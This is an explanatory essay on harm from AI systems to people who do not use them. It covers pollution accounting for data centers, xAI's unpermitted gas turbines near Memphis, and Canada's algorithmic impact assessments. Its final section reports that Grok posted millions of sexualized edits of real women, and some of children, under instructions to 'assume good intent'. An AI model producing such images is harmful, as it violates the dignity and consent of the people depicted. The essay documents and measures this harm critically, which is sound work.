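Average accounting assigns data centers a share of every plant's emissions, which can hide how much a new data center adds. Suppose a region uses 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity every hour. Wind and nuclear plants supply 600, their maximum, and coal plants supply the other 400, releasing 1 kilogram of sulfur dioxide per megawatt-hour. A new data center needs another 100 megawatt-hours, which only the coal plants can provide. Emissions rise from 400 to 500 kilograms an hour, so the data center adds 100. Average accounting spreads the 500 kilograms over all 1,100 megawatt-hours, so it assigns about 45 of the added kilograms to the data center and the other 55 to customers whose electricity use hasn't changed.

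Marginal accounting attributes the full 100 to the data center because it compares emissions with what they would have been if nobody had built the center. The average can also be too high. If the owner built wind turbines and batteries that covered the center's electricity use at every hour, the center would add no emissions, but a regional average would still attribute some to it.

Average accounting is reasonable for dividing last year's pollution among everyone who used the grid, since the shares add up to the total. For a decision on whether or where to build, the relevant figure is the marginal one, which is harder to estimate because it depends on which plants respond and over what period. Han and colleagues note that demand from data centers is already delaying the closure of coal plants in some regions, an effect that a model of only short-term changes in plant output would miss.

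In *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated how power plants respond to data centers' electricity demand. They estimate that this demand caused 650 deaths in 2023, 513 from PM2.5 and 137 from ozone. Han and colleagues attribute far fewer deaths, 401, to power plants. The accounting may explain some of the difference, but Chen and colleagues also used a much more detailed model of the atmosphere. They too found that the deaths often occur in different places from the data centers.

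### Adding carbon, and comparing the harm with the benefits

Muller, the lead author of the 2011 study, has applied its method to about 2,800 data centers operating in 2025. He estimates that they cause $24.6 billion in damage a year, $20 billion from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion from local air pollution. This estimate uses EPA's value of $190 for the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. With a value of about $50, the total falls to $9.9 billion. In 2011, he and his co-authors used the equivalent of $7.40 and found that carbon dioxide caused less than a quarter of the damage from coal plants.

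Muller's health figure, about $18 per megawatt-hour, is also lower than Han and colleagues' $38. Part of the gap comes from the value placed on each death. Han and colleagues' figure works out at about $15 million per death with illness included, while Muller counts only deaths. Both studies use average accounting, so they share its weakness.

In six of the ten states where data centers do the most damage, the damage per megawatt-hour exceeds the average commercial price of electricity. In Iowa, the damage is $152 and the price is $110, so having to pay for the damage would more than double the cost of a data center's power.

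Muller also compares the damage with what AI might add to the economy. He assumes that AI accounts for 15 percent of data centers' energy use, and so for $3.7 billion of the damage. If AI raised US output by 0.5 percent, that $3.7 billion would equal 2.4 percent of the gain. AI's share of the energy has probably grown since the estimate he relies on, but the damage would still be small compared with a gain of that size.

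But this does not justify the pollution. A company can often keep almost all of the benefit while removing much of the pollution, so the useful comparison is between the damage each ton does and the cost of avoiding it. The gains also go largely to people other than those harmed. A family downwind of a coal plant in West Virginia may get very little from a chatbot that runs in Virginia.

Han and colleagues propose one cheap way to reduce the damage. Companies with several data centers already use software to decide where each job should run. They add a health price to the software's objective, so that the cost of each unit of electricity includes both its market price and the estimated harm to health at that place and time. The health price is the penalty weight that Nokhiz and colleagues recommend, with a measured value.

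They tested the idea on the 13 US sites of a large technology company, using its energy use in 2023. The health cost fell from $393 million to $292 million, the electricity bill fell by 3 percent, and carbon emissions fell by 1 percent. Software that minimized carbon alone cut emissions by 7 percent but slightly raised the health cost, because the sites with the lowest-carbon electricity were not the ones where pollution reached the fewest people. The test assumes that each site can use up to one and a half times its normal energy, which few full data centers could do.

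The method also moves pollution from some communities to others. The total falls by a quarter, but people downwind of the plants that supply the busier sites breathe more of it, and the objective doesn't limit the increase. A developer could set a maximum increase for any one county and accept a smaller overall reduction.

### Household electricity bills

Data centers can also raise other people's electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $60 million a year on new power lines for a data center that uses a fifth of the utility's electricity. If the utility charges all customers for the lines in proportion to their electricity use, the others pay $48 million a year for lines they did not need. The data center's demand may also raise the market price of power. An increase of $2 per megawatt-hour costs a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year an extra $20. Most of that is a transfer to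 the companies that generate electricity, whereas building the lines uses up labor and materials.

Some companies have promised to pay. In *Building community-first AI infrastructure*, published in January 2026, Microsoft pledged to ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centers. Such a pledge can cover the cost of power lines if regulators check the calculations. It is less clear how it would cover a rise in the market price of electricity, which all large users cause together. The pledge also doesn't help people who breathe the exhaust.

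### The turbines around Memphis

xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX bought in 2026, avoided waiting for the grid by bringing in its own gas turbines. The dispute began at Colossus 1, its first data center in Memphis. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law group, released aerial photographs of 35 turbines there, though the company had applied to run only 15. The Shelby County Health Department at first treated turbines that stayed for less than a year as exempt from permits, then issued a permit for 15 in July.

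University of Tennessee researchers reported from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79 percent, but brief tests for the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, which did not include ozone. Neither result is conclusive, because peaks depend heavily on the weather and a few days of tests cannot show what people breathe over a year. Months of readings upwind and downwind of the site, matched to records of when the turbines ran, would be much stronger evidence.

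For Colossus 2, the company put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Black fabric covers the fence, so outsiders again had to look from above, and the news organization Floodlight took images with a drone (Simon, 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*). In an April lawsuit, the civil rights group NAACP counted at least 27 turbines. According to July emails from the state regulator, 59 turbines had no permits, twice the number the company had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, gives the regulator's count that month as 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. The company knew the number throughout, and a duty to publish it would have made the drone flights unnecessary.

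The NAACP says the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The increase is plausible because the plant's capacity had grown from at least 495 megawatts to more than three times that. But the NAACP's figure is for potential emissions, and estimating the harm requires records of how much the turbines ran and a model of where the exhaust went.

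Emissions are easier to attribute to a company here than on the grid, though linking them to a particular child's asthma is just as hard. The turbines exist to power Colossus 2, and without them the data center would have had to wait for electricity, so the company is responsible for all of their emissions.

Neighbors hear a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall does little to block, and children say it keeps them awake, according to Gaffney. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* reports that residents have proposed a class action over the noise and the fall in their home values. None of the health estimates for data centers includes noise or information on who the neighbors are. Stanciuc reports that about 94 percent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black.

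### The company's defense and the price of a violation

xAI's main defense is that it followed official advice. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would need no permits because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months. On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's case. She accepted that the regulator had given this advice, but ruled that the court did not have to follow the regulator's view and that the plant was not a mobile source under federal rules.

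The Justice Department has tried to end the lawsuit. In June it argued that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security, and the Pentagon, an xAI customer, supplied a sworn statement. The court rejected the department's attempt on October 19. Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the department can end the case.

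The NAACP is asking the court to order pollution controls as well as a shutdown, which weakens the national security argument. By a rough calculation, the controls might cost little compared with what the plant is worth. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or about $5 billion to $6 billion a year for the original 495 megawatts. If each ton of nitrogen oxides did $20,000 of harm, an invented figure, 1,700 tons would do $34 million of harm a year. A charge of $20,000 a ton would not close the plant, but it would make it worth installing any equipment that removed a ton for less than that.

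The same numbers show how a company might treat a price as permission. The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation that lasted a year would cost about $45 million, less than 1 percent of that estimated revenue, and a company in a hurry might willingly pay it. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum for the year would be about $1.2 billion. A damage charge is meant to let a company keep polluting when the benefit is greater than the harm. A penalty for running without a permit is meant to make companies go through permitting, where regulators can require controls before anyone breathes the exhaust. If the penalty is lower than the profit from skipping that review, a company can skip it and still make money.

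EPA's new turbine rule also has a separate category for small and medium turbines in temporary use, according to the agency's fact sheet (EPA, 2026). If a turbine stays for more than 24 months, the rule treats it as never having been temporary, and its owner becomes liable for failing to meet the ordinary standards from the start, though the neighbors will already have breathed its exhaust for two years.

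## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and similar duties

EPA's turbine rule can make an owner liable only after the harm is done. In an impact assessment, whoever wants to build or switch on a system studies whom it may affect before doing so, and often has to publish the result. American agencies have done this for dams and highways since the 1970s, and Canada now requires a version for software that helps federal departments make decisions about people. Canada's questionnaire covers harm to communities as well as individuals, but community harm can raise the score only by a limited amount, and most of the resulting safeguards protect the department's own clients.

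### Where a railway's effects end

These assessments are modeled on the environmental impact statement. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. The duty is procedural, so an agency that has studied the harm properly may still approve the project. Lawmakers later copied the method for privacy, policing and human rights.

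Any such study needs an outer limit, because effects have further effects. The US Supreme Court set one in a case about a planned 88-mile oil railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, which could lead to more drilling at one end and more refining at the other. Environmental groups and a Colorado county challenged the railway's approval, and a federal appeals court ruled that the agency in charge, the Surface Transportation Board, had wrongly limited its study (ELR, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, holding that the Board did not have to study the drilling or the refining. Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this a significant narrowing of environmental reviews in *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*.

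The majority reasoned mainly that courts owe agencies substantial deference on how far to look, and that NEPA refers to the "proposed action", which here meant the railway and not other projects separate from it in time or place. The Court also reaffirmed a 2004 holding that an agency need not analyze effects it has no authority to prevent, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* (2025). Three justices joined a separate opinion, listed in SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), that relied on this narrower ground. They reasoned that the Board had no authority to refuse the railway because of what other people would do with the oil.

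The majority accepted that a project's own pollution counts even if it drifts a long way. A study with these limits would therefore include the exhaust from a data center's own gas turbines. If the data center buys power from the grid, the study could leave out pollution from a coal plant in the next state, because another company runs the plant and the officials who approve the data center have no authority over it. Most of the health cost that Han and colleagues estimated for data centers comes from power plants, so a limit based on who owns the source can exclude most of the harm. The Court did have a real problem to solve, since opponents of a project can always name one more consequence to study.

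A navigation app is an easier case. The developer chooses the routes and can change them, so the extra traffic on a side street is an effect of its own product that it can prevent. The same is true of traffic that the app sends through the next town.

### Who has to complete Canada's assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It covers systems that about 97 federal institutions developed or bought after April 1, 2020, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive does not apply to the tax agency, the armed forces or private companies, but a department that buys a company's software has to assess it.

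The directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients, who are the people and businesses a department deals with. An administrative decision is one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive applies even if an official makes the final decision or the software doesn't use AI. Software that estimates how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent needs an assessment, but a spam filter does not. The directive also covers pilots that affect real clients, though it exempts laboratory tests.

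The directive applies to decisions about clients, so it does not cover many systems that harm other people. If a federal department ran the navigation app in the two-road town, the app would probably need no assessment, even though residents would still bear the noise and danger. This is because suggesting a route is not a decision about anyone's rights. The Secretariat suggests voluntary compliance for systems outside the directive, such as those that support policy decisions.

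### How the points add up

The department that wants the system itself answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning steps to reduce the risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, divides the points as follows.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
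| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The impact questions cover rights, equality and dignity, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. The tool is meant to identify risks to "individuals or communities", so a careful official could record harm to people who are not clients.

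Such an answer has limited influence on the result. The worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions would add up to 52 points, or 31 percent of the maximum, which alone would put a system only in the second of four levels. Questions about data can add more than that. The points also don't measure amounts of harm, which the dollar values for pollution try to do, so nobody can multiply them by the number of people affected or compare them with the system's benefits.

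A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points lowers its risk score by 15 percent. Consultation contributes at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that consulted nobody, inside or outside government, could still earn the other 67, or 87 percent, and receive the reduction.

The instructions tell officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation, because departments get no points for safeguards nobody can confirm. But it is lenient for risk, because a department that has never looked for harm to neighbors gets the same score as one that looked and found none. The Secretariat could instead give unknown risks the highest score until someone checks. Some harmless systems would then face extra review, but departments would have a reason to look for harm.

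### The four levels

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into. The table shows some of the duties at each level under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat has since amended the directive, but peer review and human involvement still depend on the level.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
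|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little to none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Human makes the final decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
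| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Departments must also explain their decisions to clients and tell them how to appeal, but people who are not clients get no notice, explanation or appeal. The expert review is more useful to outsiders because the department must publish it or a summary, and the reviewer can ask who else the system affects. But Level I systems need no review, and the department's own answers determine the level, so a department that underestimates the harm may also avoid the review that could have corrected its mistake.

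Departments publish the final assessment on the government's open data website in English and French. Transport Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2024), for example, concerns a program that evaluates the risk of air cargo before it is loaded onto a plane bound for Canada. Its entry includes both language versions and a machine-readable file. The program deals with shippers and airlines, but many of the people it protects are passengers who will never have heard of it.

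### What counts as a change

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. It must then review the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat's guide on scope gives examples of changes that require an updated assessment, such as better analytical capabilities, a different population of clients or use for another service. A department does not have to update the assessment for routine maintenance, security patches, retraining that leaves a model's capabilities much the same, or moving the system unaltered to another host.

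The last two exemptions could both hide harm to non-users. Retraining a route planner on newer data might send another 100 cars down a side street without changing the planner's capabilities. A new host may use electricity from different power plants, so the pollution reaches different people. The change in pollution would be tiny for a small government system, but a company that copied the exemption for a large AI model could miss a substantial change. Requiring a new assessment whenever the people affected change, whether or not they are clients, would deal with both cases.

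### An assessment of Employment Insurance claims

Employment Insurance pays benefits to Canadians who lose their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer has to recalculate the benefit. Officers receive about 300,000 of these tasks a year, and received more than 1.7 million a year during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine learning model that sorts recalculations of ended or dormant claims by whether it predicts the benefit will rise, fall or stay the same. The program can then close the claims with no predicted change and give officers more time for the rest.

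The system scored 30 risk points. The maximum at the time appears to have been 126, based on an older scoring table from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which would make the score 24 percent and put the system just inside Level I. Eighteen of the points came from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information. The questions about effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment added one point each, the minimum possible.

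In its answers, the department hardly mentions anyone other than claimants. It mentions its officers, whose workload should fall, and the insurance program, but not the partners and children who live on a claimant's benefit or the workers and employers whose premiums pay for uncorrected overpayments. It answered "No trade-offs" when asked about trade-offs between clients' interests and the program's objectives.

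In its answer about economic effects, the department puts the model's accuracy in identifying unchanged claims at 90 percent. It says the worst case is a claim that should have gone up but that the model marks as unchanged. If the figure means that one in ten claims marked as unchanged should have changed, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 errors. Some would cost families money and others would cost the program money. The department does not estimate how many of each there would be or how much money a typical error involves.

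Six of the answers are the same two sentences about reducing the backlog. The department used them to explain why the effects would be brief and why there would be little harm to people's rights, equality and dignity. Its explanation of the environmental score is also about officers' workload. The low scores may well be right, but a reader cannot check them from these explanations.

The safeguards vary in how much they help outsiders. An officer will recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, and clients can challenge a decision, but a claimant's child can do neither. Both safeguards depend on the client suspecting a mistake, and clients need not be told that software was involved if the system is Level I. Officers also check a random sample of the claims that the model marks as unchanged, which helps outsiders more because it can find errors without a complaint. The department consulted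 its legal, privacy and policy staff, but nobody outside the federal government.

The model may still be a good idea, because officers who spend less time on unchanged files can more quickly pay other people what they are owed, though the assessment does not quantify this benefit either.

### Who counts in the EU and in the ISO standard

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider group of affected people. It requires certain organizations to assess a high-risk AI system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. These organizations include public bodies, private providers of public services, and those that use AI for credit scoring and some insurance, according to *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from the Spanish consumer federation CECU. Each organization must identify the categories of people and groups its use of the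 system is likely to affect, and the risks to each. A European benefits office that followed this wording would have reason to list claimants' children.

However, the article exempts AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. These systems affect nearly everyone in an area, whether or not they chose to use them. Ordinary navigation apps are not on the act's list of high-risk uses.

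The article 27 duty was due to begin on August 2, 2026. That June the EU adopted amendments with new dates for high-risk systems, described in Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the duty now begins on December 2, 2027. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) advises businesses to treat the changes mainly as extra time to comply. Digital rights groups object in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), which calls the package a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". The law firm's description is more accurate for article 27, because the duty itself survives, but people harmed during the extra 16 months may have no assessment to consult.

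The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 has the widest scope. It offers guidance on assessing how the intended and foreseeable uses of an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies, so a company that followed it would have to consider non-users. However, the standard is voluntary, and a company that adopts it does not have to show the result to anyone.

### How well departments comply

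Canadian departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a nonprofit research group. That looks low for 97 institutions after more than four years, but some may have no system that needs an assessment. Measuring noncompliance would require a list of all the systems that need one.

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that, according to a Treasury Board official, the quality of assessments had improved but remained uneven, and agencies did not have to work with the official's team. One goal of the directive's fourth review was to "increase and verify" compliance, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. This suggests that the Secretariat was not sure how many departments complied.

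The review also produced an idea that could help non-users. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024) proposed that departments record client complaints, "unexpected impacts" and cases in which officials overrule the system, and use these records to correct problems. Unexpected impacts could affect anyone, including non-clients, but the proposal did not specify how a department would hear about them from people outside its files.

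Dutch public bodies have tested a similar tool, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment. The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) recommends that organizations share what they learn, especially when several municipalities use the same algorithm. Sharing saves work on the parts of the assessment that are the same everywhere, such as how the software reaches a result, but each municipality still has to study the people nearby because they differ from place to place.

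None of this evidence shows how often assessments prevent harm. A better test would compare the assessments that departments published several years ago with the complaints, court cases and audits that followed. If most of the harms that came to light were missing from the forms, better answers alone would not fix the method.

### Assessors with little reason to look

The organization that builds a system usually knows more about it than anyone else and has the least to gain from finding a problem. Regulators use impact assessments partly because they don't know enough about the systems to write detailed rules. A company can use its greater knowledge to define the project narrowly, choose tests it expects to pass and let its lawyers remove anything that might help someone sue. Employees who only have to complete a form may come to treat completing it as the goal. AI companies have the same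 conflict of interest when they review their own systems before release.

This problem is worse when the harm falls on non-users. A company has some reason to study its users' complaints because dissatisfied users can leave, but a side-street resident who doesn't use the system can't put that pressure on the company. Canadian departments face less commercial pressure, but they still want to reduce their backlogs.

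One reply is that an assessment can be useful even if the assessor is reluctant, because it makes people write down what they knew and why they went ahead, and the record is available if harm appears later. The Employment Insurance form is weak, but it discloses the 90 percent figure and the lack of outside consultation. Regulators who read many such records can also learn which risks recur and write firmer rules. This works only if the assessor has to publish the record and somebody reads it.

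### Who decides what an impact is

Even an honest assessor has to choose what to measure. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that the people who run an assessment construct its "impacts", which are measurable substitutes for harms. Whoever chooses these substitutes has a large say in which harms are identified. The paper argues that the people who suffer the harms should take part in choosing them.

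The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition system whose accuracy is allowed to differ by no more than 10 percent between groups, such as young Black women and older white men. A system could meet this limit and still repeatedly misidentify particular people, and the measure would not capture any money they lost or distress they suffered as a result.

The same thing can happen with traffic. Suppose a developer promises that no update will increase the traffic on any road by more than 10 percent. That permits 1,000 extra cars a day on a highway that carries 10,000, and 44 on Newtown's Hall Lane, which carried about 440 on an ordinary weekday. The same percentage applies to both roads, regardless of how close the houses are or whether a truck can get stuck. Residents of the lane would probably have asked for a limit on heavy vehicles.

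Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) treats impacts as one component of an assessment and "harms and redress" as another. This separation is useful because someone may deserve a remedy even when the measured impact is low. Canada's directive offers recourse only to clients.

### Consulting people who do not know

Giving affected people a say requires finding them, and many don't know that a system affects them. Households in Maryland are unlikely to connect their health with backup generators in Virginia, and people living beside the roads in Google's trial could hardly have known about the trial. A public meeting would attract few of these people, because they wouldn't know that the invitation included them.

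Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), made with the GovAI Coalition for government staff, explains how to identify the groups most likely to be affected, plan how to approach them and use what they say. It recommends consulting them before launch, since direct contact can expose false assumptions in the design. For physical harms, an assessor can use a model to predict where extra traffic or pollution would go, then approach a random sample of people who live there. This avoids relying on people who already have a complaint. But if the model leaves out a harm, the assessor may look in the wrong place.

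Consultation also costs money, and an organization can ignore the result. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) discuss a community-based assessment of a pilot in San José, California, that used computer vision, which is software that interprets images. A city's cameras record whoever is there. A front-page newspaper article revealed the pilot while it was under way. Young and Kneese ask who pays for such assessments and, most importantly, how organizations respond to the evidence. A city could commit in advance to publishing the findings and explaining in writing why it rejects any recommendation.

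The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that worked on trials of impact assessments in healthcare, defends them in *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* as a useful step from principles to practice. A Canadian immigration lawyer reads the published assessments to understand the software behind decisions about clients, according to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Some of those decisions determine whether spouses have to live apart, so publication can help a spouse who never applied for anything and was not consulted by any department. The lawyer can look for the right assessment because the family already knows about the decision, whereas residents with unexplained traffic would first have to learn which system to look up.

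## Grok's image editing and the people in the pictures

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into the company's social network, X. The people it harmed could easily tell which system was responsible, because Grok's own account posted the edited images. In December 2025, X let all its users edit pictures with Grok. Around New Year, many of them used it to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualized images. Independent estimates range from 1.8 million to 3 million such images in about ten days. X restricted the feature in January, but by early December 2026 none of the investigations in Britain, the EU and California appeared to have produced a decision.

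Some of the people shown had X accounts, and so had an agreement with the company, but they had not chosen to have Grok alter their pictures. Others may never have used X.

### What X changed, and when

In August 2025, xAI added a mode for adult content to Grok's website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026), a brief from a European research group. X opened image generation and editing to all its users in December, according to a lawsuit by Virginia's attorney general cited in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Making a fake image and spreading it had usually been separate acts on separate sites. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that Grok combined the two by posting each result publicly in the thread where the user had asked for it. AI Forensics found that 95 percent of the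 posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else's post.

On December 31, Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Grok's image editing feature made the images possible, but Musk's post seems to have set off the surge in requests.

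There were few safeguards against this. AI Forensics found that plain requests worked without any workarounds. Virginia alleges that xAI, in its published instructions, told the model to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). X compared images with digital fingerprints of known abusive ones, but that method cannot recognize an image Grok has just made.

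X's first correction, on January 8 or 9, limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users. About a week later, X said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower promise that covered only places where such images are illegal.

Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most of these requests, but Grok's app and website still let people make sexual content in private. This displaced the activity from X, where the person shown or a friend might at least come across the image, to the app, where only the user sees it until they share it. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the company's platform.

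### Who noticed first

The people in the pictures were among the first to object. On January 5, one woman told the Grok account to delete a sexualized image of her and said she had never given permission. Daisy Dixon, whom users had undressed in images several times with Grok, told the BBC she felt "humiliated", according to BHRRC's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. Two French lawmakers had already prompted an official investigation, which opened on January 2. AI Forensics had been collecting images since December 25 and published its first analysis on January 5.

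The next day, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, and other events may have driven the record. But engagement includes requests, images and horrified replies alike, so the images would have raised it whether or not people approved of them. User satisfaction would have been just as misleading, because it leaves out the woman in the photograph. Users are content when they get the image and unhappy when they are refused, so a safeguard would look like a defect in an ordinary test on random users.

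She could report the image, but that may not have helped. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues, in which reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright reports led to fast removals.

X could have found the problem by looking at a random sample of 20 images from its own account. If half of the account's images were sexualized, the chance that the sample would include none is about one in a million. Outsiders had a harder time finding it. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research on such images by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems.

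### Four estimates and a later one

Two others measured the surge besides AI Forensics and Conger's team at the New York Times. The researcher Genevieve Oh studied a single day of Grok's posts, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made the estimate of 3 million. Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, examined what remained after X's restrictions.

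| Source | Period | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Dec 25–Jan 1 | 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Grok's posts that day | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | Dec 31–Jan 8 | 525,000 images | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
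| CCDH | Dec 29–Jan 8 | 20,000 images | Sexualized images of anyone | 65%, or 3.0 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | Feb 19–Mar 27 | 50,041 conversations with images | Explicit requests that Grok fulfilled | 3.05% |

With the help of AI, CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 random images as sexualized, then applied that share to all of the roughly 4.6 million images from Grok's account. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the result as 3,002,712. If the sample was random, the sampling error is only about 31,000 either way. The estimate for children rests on just 101 images, which scale up to about 23,000, with a sampling error range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

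The gap of 1.2 million between the CCDH and Times estimates is due much more to different definitions than to chance. CCDH included any person in underwear or swimwear, while the Times counted only women and used a cautious threshold. CCDH also covered two more days, but that explains little of the gap, because applying its 65 percent rate to the Times's total would still give almost 2.9 million.

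CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs, the requests or whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, and some originals may already have shown swimwear, so the 3 million is not a count of non-consensual images. The figure also leaves out everything people made in the app or on the website, so it is not an upper limit on the harm.

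In the later study, an AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human reviewer confirmed only 1,526. The false alarms were about 2 percent of the innocent conversations but 42 percent of everything the model flagged, because real cases were rare. In CCDH's sample, where most images were sexualized, the same error rate would have added less than one percentage point to the share counted as sexualized. For a category as rare as sexualized images of children, however, a model that wrongly flagged one image in 200 would produce about 100 false cases, as many as CCDH found, so a person has to check each flagged image.

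Fontana and colleagues probably missed some cases too. They tested the model on 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged, and its scores imply that it missed about one case among the 100 it had not flagged. It left about 47,400 conversations unflagged in total, so a miss rate of 1 percent would mean about 470 more cases and a true share near 4 percent. One miss is weak evidence, but it suggests that 3 percent is somewhat low. They also could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of those images for being abusive.

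The table's figures of 65 percent and 3 percent can't be compared to measure a fall in abuse, because CCDH counted any sexualized image and the Delft team counted only explicit requests. AI Forensics used one measure throughout and found that the share of people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10 percent by January 13–14. That is good evidence of a real decline, although the limit to paying users had also changed who was making requests.

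### From images to people

Nobody has a figure for the harm per image, as there is for each car in the two-road town. An average would mean little, because a single picture that reaches a woman's employer may hurt her more than 50 that nobody opens. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, in which the harm included isolation and a rupture in their social lives as well as distress.

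None of the estimates for Grok shows how many people the images depict. By contrast, researchers who studied Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual videos, reported that it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak. Grok's 3 million images could depict a few hundred thousand victims or many more.

In the Delft study, about 81 percent of the people targeted appeared to be women. The model used to classify them was right about this in nearly every case the researchers checked. It also classed 23 percent as private individuals, but that figure is weak because the model identified people's public roles correctly only 52 percent of the time.

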